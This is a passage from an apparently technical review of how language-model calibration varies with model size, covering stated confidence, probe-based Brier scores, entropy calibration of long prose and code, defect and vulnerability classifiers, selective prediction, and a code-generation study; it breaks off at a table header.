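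Size may have improved the confidence values themselves in one respect, which is how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on ARC and from 0.48 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA. But the largest Gemma model had an AUROC of only 0.51 on ARC, despite an accuracy of 89%.

Shen also tested how useful these differences are in practice, by looking for confidence thresholds above which the error rate would, with 95% confidence, be at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold. Two were Qwen models on ARC, which were so accurate that they could answer nearly every question. The third was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA. Its stated confidence was of some use, since its error rate was 14% on the 44% of questions above the threshold, compared with 21.5% on the whole test.

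All eleven models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and ran in compressed form. The results don't show whether much larger models state their confidence in the same way.

### Three models on questions with matched correctness

Hager and colleagues held accuracy constant, whereas Shen let it vary and checked whether confidence moved with it. They compared post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly (780) or all three got wrong (656), so each model had an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score worsened with size, rising sharply from 8 to 12 billion parameters and less from 12 to 14 billion. They conclude that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is the same.

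Their confidence values came from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate the probability that its answer is right. Each probe was trained on 1,000 easy questions, over 90% of which the models answered correctly. The table shows results on the full MMLU-Pro question set for the probes that read the activations after the model had answered.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
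|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.455 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.406 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.683 |

On the full set, the Brier score improved with size. The trend reversed only after the selection, which can explain the reversal. The selection removed the questions that Phi-4 answered correctly but another model missed, which lowered Phi-4's accuracy by about 14 points. It also removed the questions that Llama missed but another model answered correctly, which raised Llama's accuracy by about 18 points. Such a selection makes an overconfident weak model look better and an overconfident strong model look worse.

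A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Adding accuracy and ECE in the table gives a mean confidence of at most 0.82 for Llama, 0.93 for Gemma and 0.94 for Phi-4. If each model had that confidence in every answer, the Brier scores on the selected questions would be 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41. Hager and colleagues found the same pattern, a large increase followed by a small one. But a model that is right more often should be more confident on average, and matching accuracy by selecting questions removes many of the successes that would justify the higher confidence.

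Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the selection favours extremely easy and extremely hard questions, and that they tested only three models. The models also come from three different developers, so size isn't the only difference between them. If size had no effect, three Brier scores would still increase in order of size one time in six. On the full set of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the same kind of probe had Brier scores of 0.494, 0.598 and 0.396, which show no steady trend.

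The probes may also contribute to this trend, because stronger models fail less often on easy questions and so provide fewer failures for the probes to learn from. Hager and colleagues trained other probes on deliberately impaired versions of the models, which made more mistakes on the easy questions. When they applied these probes to the original models, the Brier score on the selected questions showed no consistent trend with size. This suggests that the original trend came at least partly from the probes' training data. The experiment is therefore a reason to test probes on hard questions, but it doesn't establish that larger models are worse calibrated.

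A better test would use models of several sizes from one family, keep all the questions, and report mean confidence alongside accuracy. Shen's experiment comes close to this for stated confidence.

### Whether an answer's probability should count as confidence

Wagner and Abend object to treating a post-trained model's output probabilities as confidence. They distinguish between estimating a distribution and predicting an outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model that tries to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always output "heads", so the probability of that output should be 1. This doesn't mean the model treats heads as certain. Similarly, a model might always answer a question with "I think it was 1958, but I'm not sure". That sentence would have a probability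 of 1, although it expresses doubt.

On this view, researchers make a category error when they call the overconfidence of post-trained models a calibration failure, because the probability that a model gives an answer is not supposed to match the probability that the answer is right. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state probabilities explicitly.

If post-training pushes confidence towards 1 whatever the accuracy, larger models will have a lower ECE only because they are right more often. This argument fits models trained on rewards, because their expected reward is highest when they are completely certain. It also fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many post-trained models and the poor calibration of the Mistral model after DPO.

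But the argument is too broad if it covers every model that answers questions. Wagner and Abend hold that a prompt with a question and solved examples already turns the task into prediction, so the model's probabilities generally won't match the probabilities of events. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues used this kind of prompt, and nearly all their base models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

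Wagner and Abend's own analysis may explain this. They show that output probabilities do match event probabilities when the text comes from someone who observed the outcome and always reports it faithfully. Much of the text about capitals and birth dates comes from people who know the answer, unlike text predicting coin tosses, so the probability that such text gives "Paris" as the answer is close to the probability that "Paris" is right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be less well calibrated on questions about popular misconceptions.

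The output probabilities of a post-trained model can also be useful even if they shouldn't equal the chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, whose title says that the probabilities of chat models "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions. Such probabilities tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and rescaling can correct their overall level. The objection is a good reason not to treat a mismatch that training encouraged as a failure of the model, but the mismatch can still mislead someone who reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

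Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that token probabilities are worse. In Shen's experiment, stated confidence was nearly the same for models that were right a quarter of the time and models that were right nine times out of ten. Wagner and Abend see this as a limitation of current models that further training could fix, because a training objective can reward honestly stated probabilities. For example, the reward could be the negative Brier score. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is then −0.40 if the model states 1 and −0.24, the highest possible value, if it states 0.6.

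## Uncertainty in long generated text and code as models grow

Comparing confidence with correctness works for short answers, but a story has no single right continuation, and the sequence probability of any particular long text is close to zero. For long texts, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, instead compared how uncertain a model is about the text it writes with how badly it predicts text that people wrote. Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang took up the idea in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* and found that the gap between the two shrinks as models grow, very slowly for prose and moderately fast for code.

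### Comparing entropy with log loss

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the average of −ln(p) over outcomes drawn from the distribution itself, whereas log loss is the average over what actually occurs. A language model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal:

E[−ln P(text)] over the model's own texts = E[−ln P(text)] over human texts

On both sides, P is the probability that the model gives to a text. Researchers usually report both averages per token.

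Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy of this distribution is 0.50. If people choose the first token 80% of the time, the log loss is also 0.50 and the model is calibrated. If they choose it 60% of the time, the log loss is 0.78, so the model is overconfident. If they choose it 95% of the time, the log loss is 0.29, so the model is underconfident.

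Unlike measures that compare confidence with correctness, entropy calibration doesn't class any output as right or wrong. Cao and colleagues derive it from the calibration of classifiers by replacing the right-or-wrong outcome with log loss and dropping the requirement that calibration hold at every level of confidence. Dropping this requirement makes the test weak. Like a comparison of mean confidence with overall accuracy, it can miss a model that is too certain on some prompts and too uncertain on others.

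They also print excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. The low-entropy excerpts are repetitive or copied from the training data, and one is little more than a numbered list of storms. The high-entropy excerpts are incoherent, including a string of random characters. Those with intermediate entropy read well but aren't necessarily true. One gives August 13 as the date of a television show's debut and August 19 as the date of a showcase "the following evening".

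### Entropy rises as a model writes

Braverman and colleagues started each text with some human-written words, let the model continue, and measured the entropy of the 700th word it generated. The table gives their results as the exponential of entropy or log loss, which is roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

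| Model | Choices, from log loss on human text | Choices, from entropy on own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, trained on Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, trained on Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2, then a state-of-the-art model, had the lowest log loss of the four models and the largest increase. All four were underconfident in long texts.

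The likely cause is that a model is trained to predict each token from text people wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from its own earlier output, including its mistakes, which accumulate. This is compatible with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found low ECE when Pythia models predicted the next token of human-written text.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a very accurate model can still go badly wrong when generating long text. For example, a model might predict perfectly except that, at each word, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. Its log loss on human text would be about 0.001 per word above the minimum. Yet about 63% of its 1,000-word texts would end in gibberish, since the chance of never switching is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

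### How rare tokens could derail a text

Cao and colleagues use a similar idea to predict the effect of scale. Their simplified model is trained on m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It generates text by sampling tokens at their training frequencies. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, the text derails, and all later tokens come from a distribution whose entropy is higher by a fixed amount C.

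Let q be the chance of producing such a token at any one step. When q is small, the chance that the text has derailed by step t is about qt, so the expected entropy at that step is

H(t) ≈ H(0) + q × t × C

Entropy therefore increases linearly, with a slope that depends on q, the number of tokens that occurred exactly once in training divided by m.

To see how q changes with m, consider which tokens are likely to occur exactly once. Much more common tokens than 1 in m will recur, and much rarer ones will probably not occur at all, so most of the tokens in question have a probability near 1/m. Under the power law, their ranks are around m^(1/α), and their number is also proportional to m^(1/α). Dividing by m gives

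q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

More training data repeats some rare tokens but also introduces new ones. When α is close to 1, these two effects nearly cancel and q hardly falls. Rare tokens make up less of the data when α is larger, so q falls faster.

Cao and colleagues estimated α from token frequencies in three datasets: WikiText (Wikipedia articles), WritingPrompts (stories from an online forum) and CodeContests (solutions to competitive programming problems).

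| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent, 1/α − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The formula doesn't apply to WikiText, because it assumes an infinite vocabulary, and with α at or below 1 the probabilities of infinitely many tokens can't add up to 1. The safest prediction for WikiText is an exponent near zero, rather than the positive one the formula gives, which would mean that more data makes derailing more likely. In simulations with finite vocabularies, improvement was slightly faster than the formula predicts, as long as m was at most about a third of the vocabulary size.

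Real training sets are far beyond that limit. Current models train on trillions of tokens with vocabularies of very roughly a hundred thousand, so almost every token appears many times. Cao and colleagues suggest that concepts follow a similar power law, and that larger training sets keep adding new concepts that appear only once. This is plausible, but they measured α on the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset, which is indirect evidence about rare concepts.

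### Nineteen base models on prose and code

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). For each of 5,000 examples per dataset, they gave the model the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They defined calibration error as the model's average entropy per token minus its average log loss on human text.

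The scaling exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of this error against the logarithm of model size, separately for each model family and dataset. It averaged about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code, and differed clearly between older and newer families.

| Dataset | Predicted | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
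| WritingPrompts | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of b, cutting the error to a tenth requires increasing scale by a factor of 10^(1/|b|). That factor is ten billion when b is −0.10 and about a thousand when b is −0.33.

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over that range, calibration error would fall by 22% at the overall prose exponent of −0.05, by nearly half at −0.13, and by more than 80% at −0.35. The description of large and small models as similarly miscalibrated therefore fits the older families better than the newer ones.

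On human text, log loss stayed level or fell slightly from the first tokens to the last. The models' entropy rose instead. On prose, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose more slowly in larger models.

Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, but in the prose results, better prediction left the gap between entropy and log loss about the same. Larger models predict human text better, so their log loss is lower, and the entropy of their own prose must have fallen by about the same amount. Their better predictions justified this drop in uncertainty, but the models were still too uncertain by about as much as smaller ones.

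### Explanations for the faster improvement on code

Under the rare-token theory, the difference comes from code's higher α. The 1,000th most common token is a hundredth as frequent as the 10th when α = 1, and a thousandth as frequent when α = 1.5. Code therefore relies more on a small set of common tokens, and a larger training set is less likely to keep adding new rare tokens.

The fitted exponents are close to the predicted ones, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the theory concerns the amount of training data, m, while the plots show the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming they grow in proportion. But all the Pythia models trained on the same text, so m was constant, and the theory alone predicts no improvement with size. Pythia's results on prose fit that prediction, but its improvement on code needs another explanation.

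The evidence also comes from only three datasets, two of them prose, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more. The datasets differ in ways besides α. For example, a programming problem specifies its solution in much more detail than a writing prompt specifies a story. CodeContests covers only one kind of programming. A program with well-calibrated entropy may also still fail its tests.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers another theoretical reason for code and prose to differ. Majumdar models the dependencies between tokens in code as mostly short-range, which puts an upper limit on the accumulated error. He models those in free-form text as long-range, and proves that the accumulated error then can't fall below a certain level. This could explain why errors build up less in code, but it doesn't by itself explain why larger models improve faster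 on code. The assumption about code is debatable, since a program may use a variable hundreds of lines after defining it.

Cao and colleagues speculate that newer families differ from older ones because the later stages of pretraining now use better and less diverse text, which would leave fewer rare items to disrupt a model. They couldn't check this because Pythia is the only one of the four families with public training details.

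### Temperature and instruction tuning

Chat assistants write long, coherent texts, although even large base models derail. One reason is that developers rarely let a model sample from its full distribution. They restrict it to the more probable tokens, or apply a temperature below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable.

Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text. The increase matters because log loss also measures diversity. It is low only if the model gives reasonable probabilities to the many different things people write, including the unusual ones. In the two-token example, suppose people choose the first token 80% of the time and the model's probability for it rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The model's entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but its log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

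The temperature that made entropy match log loss was similar for all model sizes. This is consistent with large and small models being about equally miscalibrated, and it may explain why people use similar sampling settings for both.

Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects were stronger in larger models. The largest went from underconfident to overconfident, with entropy falling below log loss. Post-trained models are often overconfident in short answers too. The pattern did not hold in every family. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how their software tokenized text for those models. The researchers did not control how the models were tuned, so the effect of size after instruction tuning remains uncertain.

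### Calibration without a loss of diversity

Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce diversity in exchange for stability. Braverman and colleagues had already proved that this trade-off is avoidable. Their method raises the probability of each whole text to a power, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and chooses the power that gives the lowest log loss. With that power, entropy equals log loss, and log loss is no higher than before. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

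A practical approximation looks one word ahead and adjusts the probability of each candidate word according to the entropy of the next step. In a test on an LSTM, it lowered the effective number of choices in long generated texts by almost 20. However, the guarantee covers only the entropy one step ahead, not that of the whole text.

Cao and colleagues extend the lookahead to the end of the text. Their procedure makes a token less probable if it would lead to a continuation with high entropy. It works backwards from the last position. At each position, it sets the strength of this adjustment to minimise log loss, then trains predictors of future entropy for use at the position before it in the text.

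They prove that the resulting model has a log loss no higher than the original's, and a calibration error per token of at most about twice the error of the entropy predictors, plus a small term for imperfect optimisation. The proof assumes that an efficient algorithm can train accurate predictors of future entropy. Neural networks are good at similar tasks, but nobody has shown that they can do this one well enough. The procedure also requires far too much computation to run, because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every position. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need 100 million predictors.

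### Accumulating errors of fact

Rising entropy is only one sign of accumulating error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured mistakes directly by varying the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and checking its accuracy on later ones. It found that larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but that errors in those turns lowered accuracy even in larger models. This supports the idea that a model's own mistakes cause further ones, and that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

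Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, goes further and argues that larger models get worse faster over a long factual answer. He checked answers from three model families and estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start and end. The table shows his results for Qwen3 on one set of questions, LongFact++. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative increase | Unsupported at end | Increase in points |
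|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The title is misleading. The relative increase grows with model size mainly because the starting rate shrinks. Measured in percentage points, the increase shows no upward trend beyond 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest model was still the most reliable at the end of its answers. On biographies, the increase did grow, from 5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 32 for the largest. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported at the start of its answers, so its rate could not rise much.

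Chakrabarti measured uncertainty using semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. Most of the unsupported claims followed another in this way, and a monitor that relies on semantic entropy would be more likely to miss them, even if it caught the first error.

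## Classifiers of source code, from CodeBERT to seven-billion-parameter models

Some models label code instead of writing it. In vulnerability detection, a classifier labels a function vulnerable or safe. In defect prediction, it labels a piece of code defective or clean, or identifies the kind of defect. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Software Defect Prediction*, describe how developers use the probabilities to choose which modules to inspect first and to set a threshold based on the time they have. In most of these experiments, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, and a prediction is correct if it matches the label in the dataset.

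Those labels are often wrong. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, a widely used collection of C functions, and found that only 47% contained a vulnerability. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), the precision of models on Devign (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) fell by 29% when corrected labels replaced the original ones. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated against Devign's labels and still greatly overstate the chance that a function is vulnerable.

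### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Zhou, Sha and Peng's *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code Models* (ICSE 2024) was the first broad study of calibration in this field. They tested five pretrained models on four code-understanding tasks and found that the models could be overconfident. Temperature scaling and label smoothing both reduced overconfidence on code like the training data. On unfamiliar code, overconfidence was worse and both methods helped less.

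Desai and Durrett had seen temperature scaling fail in a similar way on unfamiliar text. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time on familiar code. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 0.8, which matches its accuracy. If its accuracy drops to 60% on a new project but its confidence before scaling is still 0.9, the same temperature leaves it overconfident by 20 points.

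Accuracy can fall further than that. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) fine-tuned models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on five vulnerability datasets, including Devign, and tested them on vulnerable and patched versions of Linux kernel code. The best detection score of any model, fine-tuned or not, was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest fine-tuned model was the worst at detection. Despite its title, the study measured accuracy and bias towards one answer, not ECE. But a classifier with two labels always gives the one it chooses a probability of at least 0.5, so if it is right half the time, it is overconfident unless it gives both labels equal probability.

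In *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025) studied classifiers that check each code change for defects as developers submit it. They compared the predicted probability of a defect with the share of changes that were defective. LApredict is a logistic regression based mainly on the number of added lines, DeepJIT is a convolutional network, and CodeBERT4JIT builds on CodeBERT, an encoder pretrained on code and text. The table gives ECE on changes to two projects.

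| Classifier | OpenStack: raw, Platt, temperature | Qt: raw, Platt, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| LApredict | 9%, 8%, 9% | 3%, 3%, 2% |
| DeepJIT | 35%, 2%, 36% | 33%, 2%, 34% |
| CodeBERT4JIT | 12%, 4%, 6% | 8%, 2%, 4% |

The errors don't follow model size, since CodeBERT4JIT is the largest of the three and its error was in the middle. Shen proved that temperature scaling can't move a probability across 0.5, and DeepJIT's results illustrate this limit. Only 13% of the OpenStack changes and 8% of the Qt changes were defective, but DeepJIT's probabilities were spread from 0 to 1. Platt scaling moved them below 0.5.

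LApredict had a low ECE on Qt, but it gave 96% of changes a defect probability below 0.5 and caught only 2.4% of the defective ones. It had some ranking ability, with an AUROC of 0.74.

### Thirteen signals from seven classifiers

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied the widest range of model sizes. They fine-tuned three encoders (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa), each with somewhat over 100 million parameters in its usual version, and four decoders, which are pretrained to predict the next token: StarCoder with 3 billion parameters, and CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion each.

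The vulnerability dataset was Devign's 27,318 functions, 2,732 of them for testing. Always choosing the more common label would be right about 54% of the time. The defect dataset was 33,822 programs from CodeChef, a programming competition site, with 6,764 for testing. Each program has one of four labels (no defect, wrong output, timeout or runtime error), and the most common label covers 40% of the programs.

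Rathnasuriya and Yang used 13 signals as measures of confidence, including the probability of the chosen label, the margin between the two most probable labels, the entropy of the label probabilities, and disagreement among several runs or separately trained copies of a model. When a signal measured uncertainty, they subtracted it from 1.

Before any correction, ECE ranged from 1.79% to 48.65% on vulnerabilities and reached 72.13% on defects. The 72.13% is for CodeBERT's mutual information, an entropy-based measure of uncertainty that isn't designed to equal the chance of being right. Neither maximum comes from ordinary label probabilities, whose ECE could not have exceeded 25.3% on vulnerabilities or 37.7% on defects, the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy in any bin. CodeBERT's label probability had an ECE of 14.6% on vulnerabilities and 9.7% on defects.

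With two labels, several of the signals are also rescaled versions of one another. If the chosen label has a probability of 0.9, the margin is 0.8, and 1 minus the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). All three rank the functions in the same order, but they can't all be calibrated. This explains why several of CodeBERT's signals ranked functions about equally well on Devign while their ECE ranged from 11.9% to over 35%.

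### Errors in the published tables

The captions of the two Brier score tables in *Beyond Confidence* appear to be swapped. In the table captioned "defect prediction", the scores for label probabilities lie between 0.225 and 0.244, a range that the paper's text gives for vulnerabilities. The models' accuracies also support a swap. CodeBERT was right on 84.4% of the defect test, so assigning every prediction a confidence of 84.4% would score 0.132. The "defect prediction" table gives 0.217 for CodeBERT's label probability after correction, which would be remarkably poor for defects but is normal for vulnerabilities. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a shorter paper, reports defect-prediction scores of 0.130 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.137 for Qwen2.5-Coder, both of which match the table captioned "vulnerability detection".

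The defect results for RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT are also identical in both Brier score and worst-bin error. Both columns probably show RoBERTa's results. After correction, mutual information has a Brier score of 0.147 in both, which is the base-rate score for RoBERTa's accuracy of 82.2%. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy of 85.4% would give 0.125.

A smaller error is in the reported class counts for Devign itself. Rathnasuriya and Yang list 14,858 vulnerable functions and 12,460 clean ones, while Zibaeirad and Vieira list the reverse.

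### Small encoders and larger decoders

The next table covers label probabilities before correction. It exchanges the Brier captions and omits GraphCodeBERT's doubtful defect values. The skill scores are calculated from the accuracies and Brier scores. The paper has no Brier score for CodeLlama's label probability on defects.

| Model | Vulnerabilities: accuracy, worst bin, skill | Defects: accuracy, worst bin, skill |
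|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.3%, 24.1%, −0.05 | 84.4%, 37.7%, 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 62.0%, 19.0%, 0.03 | 82.2%, 20.7%, 0.09 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.3%, 25.3%, −0.04 | 85.4%, –, – |
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 59.7%, 13.1%, 0.01 | 76.2%, 29.6%, 0.13 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 62.5%, 8.2%, 0.04 | 77.9%, 9.1%, – |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 59.6%, 4.0%, 0.06 | 79.8%, 29.1%, 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 61.5%, 11.7%, 0.02 | 77.9%, 29.1%, 0.20 |

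The decoders were no more accurate than the encoders on vulnerabilities and clearly less accurate on defects. Yet on vulnerabilities, all four decoders had a smaller worst-bin error. ECE can't exceed that error, so theirs was at most 13.1%, lower than CodeBERT's 14.6%. Each decoder was less accurate than CodeBERT, so the lower ECE must come from the confidence values. DeepSeek-Coder's mean confidence was at most 63.6%, while CodeBERT's was probably close to 78%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

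On defects, worst-bin error shows no consistent order, but a single prediction can distort this measure. If a bin contains only one prediction, made with a confidence of 0.9, and it is wrong, the bin's error is 90%. Rathnasuriya and Yang report ECEs of 2.9% for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder on this task, so the bins with an error of 29.1% can have held no more than a tenth of the predictions. Both decoders again had lower accuracy than CodeBERT, but their ECEs were far below its 9.7%. The skill scores also show that the decoders' confidence carried more information relative to their own base rates.

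This is some of the clearest evidence so far of better calibration without higher accuracy, but the improvement can't be attributed to size. No model family was tested at two sizes, and the encoders process code in both directions, while the decoders process it from left to right and were trained on different and much larger collections of text and code. Factors other than size can also make a large difference. CodeBERT has the same architecture and size as RoBERTa and differs in its pretraining, but its worst-bin error on defects was 17 points higher.

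The decoders may also have been fine-tuned differently. Rathnasuriya and Yang used two graphics cards with 20 gigabytes of memory each, too little for ordinary training of all the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, so they probably trained only a small set of added weights in the decoders. Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning harmed calibration much less than adjusting every weight, so it could account for part of the decoders' advantage.

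### Accepting some predictions and deferring the rest

In selective prediction, a development team accepts predictions whose confidence reaches a threshold and passes the rest to a person or another tool. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective accuracy is the accuracy among them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. If the overall accuracy is a, the ideal classifier has a selective accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and of a / c at any higher coverage c.

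Rathnasuriya and Yang measured AUARC, the average of selective accuracy over all levels of coverage. CodeBERT scored about 0.754 on vulnerability detection. Random deferral would give 0.633, the model's overall accuracy a, because it leaves accuracy unchanged on average. An ideal ranking would give a − a × ln(a), or 0.923. CodeBERT's score was roughly two fifths of the way from random to ideal.

Rescaling can do little to improve this. Platt scaling with a positive slope, like any strictly increasing function, keeps the predictions in the same order. At a coverage of 60%, the team accepts the 60% of predictions with the highest confidence, and these are the same predictions, with the same mistakes, before and after rescaling. Selective accuracy is therefore unchanged at every coverage, and so is AUARC.

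Suppose five predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and rescaling lowers them to 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. A team that accepts the three most confident predictions still accepts the same three, but a team that accepts everything above 0.75 now accepts one instead of three. Because the order is unchanged, rescaling doesn't offer a better combination of coverage and accuracy, but calibrated values do help the second team choose a threshold for an acceptable risk of error.

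Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of CodeBERT's entropy signal on vulnerabilities from 12.9% to 2.2%, while AUARC stayed near 0.754. The method fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give many predictions the same value. If the threshold falls within such a group, the choice of which predictions to accept becomes arbitrary.

Correcting mutual information on defects is a more extreme case. Isotonic regression lowered CodeBERT's ECE from 72.13% to 0.10%. The worst-bin error was also 0.10%, and the Brier score was 0.132, the same as from always predicting the base rate. Apparently the correction gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to the base rate. After correction, the AUARC for mutual information was at most 0.843 across the seven models. This is slightly below CodeBERT's accuracy, so for CodeBERT, using mutual information to decide which predictions to defer was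 no better than deferring at random.

Ordinary temperature scaling can also depart slightly from the rule when there are more than two labels, as Rabanser and Papernot point out. Suppose one prediction has probability 0.58, with three other labels at 0.14 each, and another has probability 0.55, with one other label at 0.45. A temperature of 2 lowers the first to 0.40 and the second to 0.53, which reverses their order. They found that such changes have only a small effect on selective accuracy.

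Rathnasuriya and Yang use the name temperature scaling for a different method, which divides the confidence by T rather than dividing the logit. With T = 2, their method changes a confidence of 0.9 to 0.45, while the usual method changes it to 0.75. Their method raised the ECE of CodeBERT's label probability from 14.6% to 20.3% on vulnerabilities, but this result is not evidence against the usual method, which Zhou, Sha and Peng found effective.

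Correction also helps little when a classifier is already well calibrated. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's shorter paper, Platt scaling raised DeepSeek-Coder's ECE on defects from 2.9% to 5.6%. Isotonic regression lowered it to 1.5%, but the Brier score stayed at 0.130.

Choosing better which predictions to accept requires a signal that ranks them better. Rathnasuriya and Yang trained a small model to predict correctness from the raw scores of all the labels, which contain more information than the top probability alone. The Brier score fell from 0.130 to 0.098 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 0.137 to 0.089 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Since ECE was already low, most of that gain must have come from separating correct predictions from wrong ones. At 80% coverage, more than 90% of the accepted predictions were correct, compared with just under 80% of all predictions.

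## The 2025 study of code generators: confidence against passing tests

Unlike a defect classifier, which labels existing code, a code generator writes new code, and one wrong token among hundreds can make that code fail. Spiess and colleagues compared the confidence of three generators with whether their code worked, in what they believe was the first study of calibration in real-world code generation. They also tried to correct the confidence values with Platt scaling and with solved examples in the prompt, but the uncorrected values are the most relevant to the effect of scale, because rescaling removes differences in the overall level of confidence.

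### Tasks, datasets and models

In function synthesis, the model receives a function's name, inputs and description and writes its body. The problems, most of them artificial, came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Spiess and colleagues left out about 75 MBPP problems whose reference solutions failed the tests.

In line completion, the model supplies one line of an existing function, as it would in a tool like GitHub Copilot. The lines came from DyPyBench, which has 50 popular Python projects with their test suites. Each function had a written description, a body of at least three lines, and tests that ran all of its code.

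In program repair, the researchers showed the model which line was faulty, and the model rewrote it. The bugs from Defects4J come with tests. ManySStuBs4J, or SStubs for short, has many more bugs but no tests, so a repair counted as correct only if it exactly matched the known fix.

The three models date from 2021 to 2023. Codex was OpenAI's model for code. CodeGen2 has 16 billion parameters and, unlike the version of GPT-3.5 in the study, was not instruction-tuned. Each model wrote one answer per problem and always chose the most probable next token, because busy developers usually look only at the first suggestion. The table shows the share of answers that passed all tests or, for SStubs, matched the fix.

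| Dataset | Examples | CodeGen2 | Codex | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
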